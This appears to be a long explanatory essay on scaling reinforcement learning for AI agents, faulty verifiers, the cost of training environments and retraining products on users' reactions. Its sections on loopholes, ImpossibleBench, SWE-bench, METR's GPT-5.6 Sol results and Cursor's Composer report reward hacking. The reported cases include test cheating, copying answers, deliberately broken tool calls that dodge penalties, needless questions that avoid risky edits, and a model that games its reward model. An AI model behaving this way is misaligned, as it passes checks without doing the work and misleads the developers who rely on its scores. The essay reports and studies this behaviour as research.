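At first, developers could increase reinforcement learning quickly because they had started from so little. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its computing for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. Two tenfold increases would take R1-Zero's reinforcement learning from 3.75% of the computing used for its pre-training to 375%. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord expects such increases to become impractical soon. From OpenAI's published results, he estimates that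 a model needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to gain as much as it would from 100 times more computing while it works. The research organisation Epoch AI disputes how much follows from this in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), arguing that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

Shen and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Models with more pre-training also improved faster during reinforcement learning. How fast a model learns from practice therefore depends partly on what it already knows, as it does for employees.

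### Parallel attempts and repeated problems

Running many copies at once shortens training, but only up to a point. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on how best to divide a fixed number of rollouts. The total is

C = B_p × n × M

where B_p is the number of problems per step, n is the number of attempts at each problem and M is the number of times the software updates the weights. Small groups of attempts gave faster progress at first but levelled off early. With more computing, larger groups did better, because they produced more reliable advantages on easy problems and found rare successes on hard ones. At a pass rate of 1%, for example, a model needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one pass.

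But the best group size eventually stopped growing. On the easier problems, with 32 problems per step, no group size beat 512, though the researchers tried sizes up to 2,048. The limit was lower on harder problems. Beyond these sizes, updating the weights and trying again worked better than making more attempts with the old weights. This fits Patel's expectation that merging more and more copies will bring diminishing returns.

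Repeating problems did little harm. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of practice constant but drew it from smaller and smaller sets of maths problems. Models did about as well when they went through a small set 25 times as when every problem was new. They clearly began to overfit only at 100 repetitions, learning the particular problems at the expense of general skill. Arrow thought that people learn little from repetition. A model may learn more from it because it tries something different each time and learns only a little from each attempt. Repetition is useful for an agent with few examples, but it doesn't reduce the computing needed, because the number of attempts stays the same.

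### What practice in one subject does for others

An employee who gets better at one part of a job often gets better at others, but it is hard to predict whether a model will. Tan and colleagues trained models only on maths and found steady improvement on other maths tests, marginal gains in programming and science, and worse results on logic puzzles for the larger models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same maths problems, and on many other subjects one improved while the other got worse. Both studies fit Ord's suggestion that reinforcement learning produces depth in the subjects a developer chooses and less of the breadth that came from pre-training. But these models were small by current standards, and leading developers train theirs on far more subjects at once.

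Researchers also disagree about whether practice gives a model new abilities or makes it use the ones it has more reliably. One test is to let the model try each problem many times and count how many it solves at least once. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that training usually raised the success rate on a single attempt but reduced the number of maths problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. The trained model tried fewer methods. On one programming question, it used three in 16 attempts before training and one afterwards.

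Training had the opposite effect on BoxNet, a task the model could rarely do at first. The success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Similarly, Shen and colleagues found that on hard chess puzzles, training brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, although it also reinforced some wrong ones. Neither study shows that a model learned something it could never have done. But practice can turn a method that a model uses once in a thousand attempts, which has no practical value to an employer, into one it uses regularly.

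### Spreading the cost over many users

Patel reports that optimists respond to this inefficiency by arguing that one training run serves billions of sessions. Spread over a billion sessions, a run of 100,000 GPU-hours comes to about a third of a GPU-second per session. No company could train employees that way, because each person has to learn separately and can work on only one project at a time.

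This works for tasks that many customers share. A quirk in one company's billing software comes up only in that company's sessions, so few users share the cost of training a model on it. Patel accepts that training on common tasks has enormous commercial value, but argues that many jobs, including software engineering, also involve daily problems unlike anything in the training data.

The optimists also expect agents to pick up such things within a session. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel agrees that models have improved at this as developers have done more reinforcement learning. A slow training process may therefore produce models that learn quickly, and Astra's results in unfamiliar games are consistent with that. But Patel considers it an open question whether the skill extends to work that lasts for months. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's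 chief executive, that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. If models have to practise on long tasks to become good at them, developers will need long rollouts, which provide the least information per token.

### Teaching more per attempt

A developer can also get more information from each rollout. The simplest way is to give partial credit, for example by scoring an agent on the share of tests it passes. Another is to have a second model score the intermediate steps. According to *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), scores for the final outcome take little compute but give a weak training signal, while models that judge intermediate steps need compute of their own.

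Cursor, the company behind the Tab feature mentioned earlier, uses written feedback on single steps. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and then makes hundreds of valid tool calls, so the mistake hardly affects its final score. The developer goes back to the point just before the mistake and inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools. With the hint in context, the model becomes less likely to choose the missing tool and more likely to choose a real one. Training then adjusts the weights so that, for that step only, the model's choices without the hint move closer to its choices with the hint.

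The final score alone would give the model at most one bit of information about the entire rollout. The hint provides much more information, specifically about the step that went wrong, because it changes the probability of every token the model might have chosen there. A commenter on Dwarkesh Patel's website makes a similar point about AlphaGo, which learned to imitate the moves it would choose after searching ahead. The commenter estimates that this gave it hundreds of bits per game, so the success of game-playing programs is weaker evidence for learning from wins and losses alone than it seems.

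Cursor did not report how much the hints helped. The model's overall improvement can't be credited to them, because Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as the previous version, and Cursor made the tasks harder as the model began to solve most of them. The method also requires a person or another model to find the faulty step and write a useful hint, which takes more work than running a test and may be difficult when a mistake produces no error message.

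*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes a reply from Greenblatt, who thinks that the way people learn on the job differs from reinforcement learning only in degree. In his account, people notice that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and their brains update efficiently from that single event. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each update, but he thinks both gaps are shrinking.

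## Evidence on faulty feedback and hard-to-build training environments

Verifiers also misjudge work. The tests for the billing company's leap-year bug might pass a repair that is wrong, or fail a correct one because it writes dates in a different format. Suppose they pass a share a of wrong repairs and fail a share b of right ones. A right repair then scores 1 − b on average and a wrong one scores a. The difference is

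J = 1 − a − b

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. If a is 10% and b is 30%, J is 0.6.

Reinforcement learning depends on this difference because it compares attempts with one another. The scores still vary by chance about as much as before, and averaging over N attempts shrinks that variation in proportion to 1/√N. The model therefore needs 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many attempts to tell right repairs from wrong ones as reliably as it would with a perfect verifier.

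Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the formula by assuming that the verifier's error rates are the same for every task and answer, and that its mistakes don't depend on the model's choices. Under these assumptions, errors are random, and the model can't learn to cause or avoid them.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed how random verifier errors affect a whole training run. In their analysis, wrong answers eventually die out as long as J is above zero, meaning the verifier passes right answers more often than wrong ones. Errors then only slow this down. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, training makes the model worse. They found the same threshold when they trained a small model to write Python code and deliberately corrupted its scores.

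Other experiments only partly support this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, when experimenters reversed the scores on 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% with correct scores. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although J was still 0.4. With a limited budget, slower learning also means a worse final result. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, the model scored 20.8 with error-free feedback. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful failures and 14.6 when most were wrongful passes.

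The table applies the formula to error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected. The last column gives the number of rollouts needed relative to a perfect verifier, if the errors are random.

| Verifier for maths answers | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | J | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules that compare the answer with a key | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 1.2 times |
| A language model acting as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 4.0 times |
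| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 2.9 times |

Graders that use fixed rules tend to reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2. Language models used as graders more often accept wrong answers.

Wrongful passes matter most on hard tasks. Suppose a model repairs a certain bug correctly in 2% of attempts, or 20 in 1,000. A verifier with the error rates in the first example passes 14 of the 20 correct repairs and 98 of the 980 wrong ones, so seven in eight passes go to wrong repairs. If these come from unrelated mistakes, training doesn't reinforce any one mistake much, but if most of them come from the same trick, the model will learn it.

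### Loopholes that practice reinforces

Researchers knew about this danger before they began training models on tests and answer keys. At that time, developers often scored answers with a second model that predicted which ones people would prefer. Gao and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when training pushes such a score so far that it keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, credit them with deriving scaling laws for this effect. Tests and answer keys seemed much harder to cheat than a model of human preferences.

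Egashira and colleagues examined how a flaw in an otherwise perfect answer checker affects training. Their models practised sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the checker wrongly failed correct answers written in a common format, the models learned to avoid that format and ended up almost as good as models trained with a perfect checker. Passing wrong answers did more damage. One checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, and by about step 50 of training nearly every attempt passed. Because the attempts then got nearly identical scores, the models stopped learning well short of what they could have reached.

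Another checker passed any answer that contained a particular keyword. According to Gupta and Joshi, a model that would have reached 85.6% with a perfect checker reached only 64.3% when the keyword was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". "Certainly" fits easily at the start of a correct solution, but to include "python", the model began writing imitation computer code with an invented result and stopped doing the calculations.

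Practice makes this worse because training reinforces any attempt that passes, even if the work is wrong. Suppose that two of eight attempts repair the leap-year bug properly and another passes by using a loophole. All three have an advantage of +1.29, so training reinforces the loophole as strongly as each proper repair. If the loophole works every time and the proper repair only sometimes, the model uses the loophole more and more. The share of wrong work that passes then rises during training and J falls, which would happen sooner in an agent that ran all night.

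A low error rate before training is therefore little protection. Egashira and colleagues saw a complete collapse even when the verifier at first passed very few wrong answers. But a model can't exploit a flaw it never comes across, and in one of their tests a flaw that worked only half the time did no lasting harm. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. They also found that one verifier caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. That result comes from fixed sets of answers, not a training run, but it suggests that a verifier can become inadequate as the model improves.

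### How often agents exploit a flawed score

Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. It is hard to count because a program that passes its tests through cheating may look like any other passing program. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, solved this by altering the tests in two sets of programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told agents to follow the instructions and to stop if they found a faulty test. An agent could then pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set drawn from real software projects, but on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems altered in the same way.

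Repeated feedback made cheating more common. When agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed, their cheating rate on a set of altered software tasks rose from 33% to 38%. Their pass rate on the unaltered tasks also rose, from 80% to 83%, averaged over all the models.

Developers can reduce cheating without changing the model. On one set of problems, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. Hiding the tests brought cheating on the software tasks close to zero but also made honest work worse. Zhong and colleagues also let agents report a bad test and stop, as a programmer would. This option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

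All of those models are now old, but *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, September 2026), a study by researchers at the data company Scale AI, covers newer ones. The researchers examined 3,810 attempts that had passed tasks in five sets of tests for agents. Language models judged whether each pass was legitimate, and the researchers counted one as reward hacking only if the record showed a method, an intention and a connection with the score. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of tasks from real software projects, they compared the tasks that successive models had passed. The table shows how many of these tasks involved reward hacking in at least one passing attempt.

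| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Model of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Most of the reward hacking consisted of finding and copying an existing solution. The rise and fall may partly reflect different opportunities to cheat, because Luo and colleagues used records of past runs in which agents had different access to the internet and to a project's history. The latest models also passed fewer tasks, but this explains only a little of the fall at Anthropic, since Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. Two of the researchers checked a small sample of the judges' verdicts by labelling 39 attempts by hand. They agreed with each other on 31, and the judges agreed with them on those 31.

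Reinforcement learning may itself encourage reward hacking. DeepSeek produced R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to its V3 model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that on one test, V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of zero in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the source of the R1-Zero figure. These rates are weak evidence of how the models would behave on other work. When *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) compared models across 21 games with planted flaws, a model's behaviour with one kind of flaw didn't predict its behaviour with another.

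The problem also occurs in commercial training. Luo and colleagues cite reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi's MiMo team that their agents looked for answers in unintended ways during training. The MiMo team now uses a separate agent to search its training environments for leaks. Repairing an environment is difficult because a repair can miss other leaks. In one of Luo and colleagues' own repairs, a patch closed the route that an agent had used, but the hidden material remained readable elsewhere, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts. Another task had looked far easier for agents than it was because three models had all passed by retrieving a published answer. After the researchers cut off internet access, three models made three attempts each, and only one attempt succeeded.

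### Coding tests that misjudge work

Automatic scoring can be wrong even in programming, which should be the easiest kind of work to score because a computer can run the result. SWE-bench asks agents to fix real bugs in open-source software. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts check each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

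The figure doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI picked problems that a model had struggled with. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the set would have such tests, although three experts had approved every problem. Checking 10,000 training tasks as thoroughly would take 30,000 expert reviews.

The same tests also pass wrong work. According to Gupta and Joshi, researchers searched for faulty repairs that would pass the tests in a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and found one for 28.5% of the tasks. This figure isn't a value for a, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses that an ordinary attempt might never find. But reinforcement learning also searches for whatever passes, so the figure is a reasonable warning of what long training might find.

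OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. On its 731 public tasks, the leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this set too, using software that searched models' attempts and failures for signs of flawed tasks. Luo and colleagues' results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from the same benchmark, so part of the rise in pass rate may reflect copied solutions. Anyone who used the benchmark to measure how fast agents improve at programming would have counted any copied solutions as progress.

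In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness (METR, 2026). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR usually counts attempts that break the rules as failures. This put Sol's 50% time horizon at about 11.3 hours, while counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but it also removed most of the evidence on several long tasks, and R&D World reports a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

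METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest counts every task on which Sol cheated as a failure, although Sol might have completed some of them without cheating. The highest counts those tasks as successes, even though Sol broke the rules. The lowest is probably the most useful to an employer, because getting around a test doesn't fix the bug.

### What a training environment needs

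In 2026, Barber and Denain reported for Epoch AI on the companies that build training environments, drawing on the views of 18 people at start-ups and AI laboratories. People do nearly all of the work they describe. An environment for fixing a software bug needs little more than a copy of the code and a set of tests. For office work, the builder may have to imitate a whole application, with realistic data and working menus.

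The tasks need to be hard but possible. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2–3% of attempts, or once in 64 or 128. At 2%, most groups of eight attempts would contain no success, so training on such tasks needs larger groups. If a model never succeeds, the developer can't tell whether the task is difficult or broken unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. One person suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. As the model improves, tasks therefore stop being useful for training, and someone has to supply harder ones.

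The people Barber and Denain interviewed considered resistance to reward hacking the most important sign of a training environment's quality, though they thought models had become less prone to it over the previous year. Verifiers took many rounds of revision. One laboratory researcher complained that people often have an AI model clone a website, and that the buggy result is useless for training. An agent that practises on such a clone may learn to work around bugs that the real site doesn't have.

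The costs vary widely:

| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| Writing one task with its verifier | $200 to $2,000, and rarely $20,000 |
| Computing used to train on one task | about $2,400 |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |

The $2,400 computing estimate comes from Mechanize, a company that builds environments. It implies that a bad task can waste more money than it cost to write. If the estimate assumes a perfect verifier, the same learning with a J of 0.6 would take 2.8 times as much computing, or about $6,700. The developer could therefore spend up to another $4,300 on improving the verifier and be no worse off. Extra computing does not help if the flaw is a loophole.

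A single copy of an application may support hundreds of tasks. With 300 tasks, the $300,000 copy adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Writing the tasks at $1,000 apiece would cost another $300,000 and training on them about $720,000, for a total of about $1.3 million. That is a reasonable price for software that thousands of companies use, but not for the billing company's in-house system, which a new programmer can learn by using it.

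Money doesn't seem to limit the largest developers. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Supervision was scarcer. Founders said they could find experts to write tasks but found it hard to manage them and check their work, and one said this was the only thing keeping the company from earning more. The interviewees sell or buy environments, and sellers have an interest in describing good ones as rare. Still, the OpenAI audits support their claim that checking tasks is difficult.

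### Why a computer program is easier to practise on than a website

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that agents have been slower to learn to use ordinary websites and applications than to write code because the tasks are harder to repeat. A developer can easily check whether an agent has ordered the right item or submitted a tax form, but must also be able to repeat the task many times in parallel from exactly the same starting point, which Patel calls grindability. Software projects are easy to copy, but if a thousand agents go through the same checkout at Amazon, the company will notice and block them. Amazon has already blocked most AI agents from its site, according to Barber and Denain, and sued Perplexity over a shopping agent.

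Repetition matters because training assigns credit by comparing attempts at the same task. If an agent attempts the same repair eight times, only its actions vary, so differences in the scores reflect its choices. When it tries eight times to book a flight on a live site, prices may also change or the last seat may sell between attempts. These changes act like random errors in the score, and the model needs more attempts to average them out. Some attempts also have lasting effects, since an agent can't easily take back an order or an email.

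Coding fits Patel's explanation because training environments are plentiful and scores on SWE-bench Pro have risen steeply, even allowing for copied answers. Slow progress with websites would fit it too, but he names two other causes that would have the same effect. Pre-training data contains much less good material about screens than about text, and video fills up the context window quickly. Comparing coding scores with computer-use scores can't separate these causes, because the two kinds of work differ in all three respects. A better test would compare applications that developers have cloned with similar ones they haven't. If Patel is right, agents should improve much faster in the cloned applications, even though material about screens is equally scarce for both.

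### Outcomes that take months or years

Patel's harder cases are building a business, winning a lawsuit, trading profitably and getting a candidate elected. Nobody can rerun an election with one speech changed. Results in these cases may take years, and they depend on many things besides the agent's decisions.

Running more copies doesn't solve this, because the updates have to happen one after another. Cheng, Huang and colleagues' modest training run on maths updated the weights 200 times, each time using fresh attempts by the latest version of the model. If each attempt meant running a business for a year, 200 updates would take 200 years, however many copies ran at once. A developer could save time by learning more from each year or by reusing old attempts, but the market would change in the meantime. And a thousand agents that opened similar businesses at once would compete with each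 other for customers.

A person who starts a business can't repeat the year either, but people still learn something from one failure, from early signs of trouble and from what happened to others. Patel concludes that in such fields a learner must learn a lot from few attempts.

*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to an earlier essay of his, suggests breaking long tasks into parts. Doing a small company's taxes, for example, involves finding receipts, requesting missing invoices, sorting expenses and filling in forms. An accountant or another AI system can check each part, and most parts come up often enough to practise. People also rarely work for hours without checking anything. This approach works well for taxes, where correct parts add up to a correct whole, but less well for running a business. A manager can check at once whether an advertisement went out, but may not know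 for a year whether advertising was the right use of the money. Scoring the agent on this month's sales would give faster feedback, but the score would be flawed because an agent could raise sales with discounts that ruin the company.

### Agents that build their own practice environments

Patel expects the shortage of cloned applications to ease once AI systems can write accurate clones themselves. Rebuilding a whole application would also be good practice for a coding agent, so one investment would improve two skills. According to jxzhangjhu's *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a typical test set for agents contains a few dozen to a few hundred tasks written by hand, which is enough to measure a model but far too few to train one.

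Attempts to build training environments automatically have had mixed results so far. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which language models wrote new tests to close loopholes in coding tasks. In 61.9% of cases, the tests were defective and rejected the known correct solution. However, a program that ran each proposed repair before accepting it fixed nine of 11 exploitable tasks for a total of $3.60. Agents can evidently produce environments cheaply, as long as an independent check can catch their mistakes.

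A developer can check a copy of a website against the original by taking the same actions on both and comparing the results. Next year's customers can't be observed yet, so a simulation of them can't be checked this way. Agents could practice by running thousands of businesses in a simulated market, but they would be learning how the simulated customers behave. If those customers behave unrealistically, practice will reinforce strategies that exploit the flaw, and the developer may discover it only when a real business fails.

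The other hope is that agents won't need an environment for every job. Patel describes the laboratories' bet that a model could acquire general skills, such as planning, recovering from errors and learning new rules quickly, by practising millions of checkable tasks in thousands of settings. It could then use these skills in a business or a campaign without having practised either. He calls it an open question whether this would work, even if developers raised their spending on environments from billions of dollars to a trillion.

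Astra's performance in short, unfamiliar games supports the bet, but the evidence on transfer between subjects is weaker. Maths training had mixed effects on other subjects, and one founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but improve other abilities less than other kinds of task do. Another interviewee recommended tasks that share skills, so that progress on one helps with the next. That advice assumes that skills transfer mainly between similar tasks. If so, developers would still need environments fairly close to each kind of work they want agents to do.

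The actual workplace is the only training environment that developers don't have to simulate. Patel estimates that laboratories already use 30–50% of their computing to run models for customers. Training on that work would show developers what companies want from an agent and which mistakes it makes there. But it would also bring back the problems that simulated environments avoid, because each customer request happens only once and the customer may never say whether the work was good.

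## Products retrained on their users' reactions

Most developers don't train on this workplace experience. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that they are wasting the most valuable data they could get. He compares current models to a brilliant graduate student who studies case after case in class but never gets an internship.

Suppose the billing company's programmer deletes one of the agent's edits and writes her own. She has given the developer a free example of a mistake and how to correct it. The agent can save a note for its own later sessions, but the note doesn't help other companies that use the same model, and the developer's next model may make the same mistake.

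### Why developers keep the weights fixed

Transformer points out that if every reaction changed a model's weights, malicious users could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its initial training. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warns that if a model keeps learning after its release, its earlier safety tests may no longer be valid.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta handled such problems with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The characters provide company and entertainment and do little work as agents, but the account is unusually detailed. Meta trained 15 versions of the model, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. Version 7, the last before the launch, scored 50.5% on a set of hard maths problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model Meta had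 started from. On one programming test it scored 66.6%, compared with Llama's 86.0%. These losses occurred even though Meta had mixed in some of Llama's original training data to limit them. They came from specialising the model in conversation, before the public had used it, and would be unacceptable in a billing agent.

Privacy is easier to protect in a chat product than in billing software. Meta filters out conversations with identifying details before anyone annotates them or trains on them. An agent in billing software works on customers' names, amounts and the company's own code, so removing them may also remove what the agent needs to learn from. The start-up Trajectory sells retraining from product feedback to other companies, and its talk in Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning* covers ways to learn from interactions without training on customer data. Inc. Russia names Harvey, which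 makes AI for lawyers, and Nvidia among Trajectory's customers, but gives no results.

Users' reactions are also hard to interpret. Someone who keeps chatting with an agent may like its work or may be asking it again to fix the same bug. Meta tried five kinds of reaction and kept two: whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and whether the user gave a thumbs-up. It used these only to select training examples. The main reward came from a model that predicted trained annotators' preferences between two responses.

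The annotators often disagreed, and this hid one such model's improvement. When Nie and colleagues tested the model against single annotators' choices, its accuracy was 59.0% both before and after training. On pairs where three annotators agreed, its accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.9%.

*InitGen* (2026), which describes a model that suggests ways to start using an assistant, reports that very active users supply a large share of the feedback. The model worked better when training accounted for differences in user activity.

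### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions several times a day, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026). Software on each user's computer records responses to Composer's work, such as keeping an edit or sending a complaint. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version and turns the responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights and tests the new version to check that it hasn't become significantly worse. If the new version passes, Cursor releases it to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them. The cycle takes about five hours.

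Cursor retrains its model quickly because feedback goes out of date. Reactions to last month's model concern mistakes that the current one may no longer make, and training on them can push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Meta's results support this. When Nie and colleagues trained the same model on conversations with either the latest version or earlier ones, the newer conversations led to 10.6% more engagement per active user.

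Fresh data is still noisy, and Jackson and colleagues write that each update needs a large batch of interactions to make any progress. They accept this because real use includes the person giving the instructions, the part of the workplace they find hardest to simulate.

### What Cursor's figures measure

In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. Cursor reports that in such testing of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%.

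Cursor doesn't report confidence intervals, the number of participants or the length of the test. Still, chance may not be the main worry. If 80% of edits stayed in place before, and 2.28% is a relative increase, the share rose to about 82%. Roughly 8,000 independent edits in each group would usually be enough to detect that difference. A company that collects billions of tokens every few hours should have far more edits, although many come from the same users and so aren't fully independent.

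The measure shows that users kept the code, which is some evidence that it worked, but kept code can still contain faults. A repair to the billing software made in March 2026 that ignores leap years could go unnoticed until 29 February 2028. The figures also come from Cursor, which has a commercial interest in them.

Cursor updates the model every five hours, but that doesn't determine how fast the model improves. If the 2.28% gain took a week, it came from about 34 releases, with an average gain of about 0.07% each. If it took three months, it came from about 430 releases, with an average gain of about 0.005% each. The model would improve about 13 times as fast in the first case, on the same release schedule.

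The figures don't show whether gains build on one another, either. Cursor also plots the training score of successive versions, but a model can raise that score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A better test would be to keep one old version running for a small random group of users and compare it with the current version every month.

Meta's record comes closer to such a test because it covers eight releases over about nine months. Each release went through a seven-day A/B test against the previous version. Nie and colleagues measured engagement breadth, which is how regularly people used the characters, and engagement depth, which is how much those users interacted with them. Seven of the eight versions improved both. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. The exception, version 12, left breadth unchanged and lowered depth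 by 2.9%.

These gains would multiply from version to version if they lasted, but seven days is too short to rule out a passing interest in something new. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the model updates don't account for all of the long-term growth in engagement. Some of the gains came from new features. Adding image generation on request in version 9 raised breadth by 1.7% on its own. For a billing agent, more engagement could be a bad sign, since a customer whose bug is fixed has no reason to keep talking.

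### How Composer avoided bad scores

Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. It has to call a tool to read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first threw out any example with a broken call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples never brought a negative reward. If a good edit earns 1 point and a bad one loses 1, a genuine attempt at a task that Composer gets right 20% of the time scores −0.6 on average. Composer could avoid that expected loss by making a broken call. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

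Composer also began to ask needless questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and there was no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Such questions are useful when a request is vague, but nothing in the reward kept Composer from asking too many, and it would have kept making fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

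Making fewer suggestions can also be a real improvement. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) reports that retraining Cursor Tab on users' reactions led it to show 21% fewer suggestions, which users accepted at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Unlike Composer, which left out edits that users wanted, Tab had learned to leave out unwanted suggestions.

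Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users need working code and object when they don't get it, and their objections reveal flaws in the reward. This works only if the objections reach the developer. When Composer made a broken call, Cursor discarded the example, so any annoyance it caused couldn't affect training. Users also can't object to a fault they haven't noticed, such as a bad leap-year repair.

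Version 12 of Meta's model is a better example of users exposing a flawed score. On conversations from real users, Meta's reward model scored the new version's responses higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50–65%. On conversations from internal testers, it scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, people then used the characters slightly less. The new version had learned to write responses that scored well, partly, it seems, by using more emojis. Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning, and the next three versions raised engagement again.

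At both companies, people diagnosed the fault and repaired the reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, reports experiments with four kinds of reward, including users' reactions, and concludes that no fixed reward keeps working as a model becomes more capable. If so, people will have to keep doing this repair work for as long as a product learns from use.

### Longer tasks and rarer feedback

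Most of Composer's tasks are still short, and Cursor gets the user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for several hours before anyone looks at the result. Feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge finished work instead of a single edit.

The earlier formula for faulty verifiers shows how this trade-off might work. Suppose that judging finished work raises J, the measure of how well verdicts separate good work from bad, from 0.4 to 0.8. The developer then needs only a quarter as many verdicts, which makes up for tasks that take four times as long. But if the agent reports every four hours instead of every ten minutes, the developer gets one twenty-fourth as many verdicts, and clearer judgement can't make up for a drop that large.

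A clear verdict on the whole task also gives little information about which step went wrong. Cursor tried to solve this problem with its written hints. A five-hour cycle no longer works once a task takes longer than five hours, because Cursor has already replaced the version that did the work by the time the user responds.

### Should deployed models keep learning?

Behdin and colleagues argue that a model should never stop learning if it receives a usable reward after release and its surroundings are too complex to master beforehand. Most products have to keep learning because the model's own actions change its surroundings, outside conditions change, its owners change their goals, and situations come up that training never covered. A program that has solved draughts can stop, because nothing more it learns could improve its results.

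Meta's annotations show how quickly a model with fixed training can go out of date. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on data up to late September 2024. It predicted annotators' choices correctly 72.5% of the time in the September batch but only 57.5% in the late December batch, where guessing would give 50%. A version also trained on the later data got 74.2%.

The most profitable example in *Position* is Lyft's system for assigning drivers to passengers, which since 2021 has updated itself from the results of its own decisions. It let drivers complete millions more rides a year and brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. But the system does not write code or hold conversations. Before introducing it everywhere, Lyft also tested it extensively by switching back and forth between the old system and the new.

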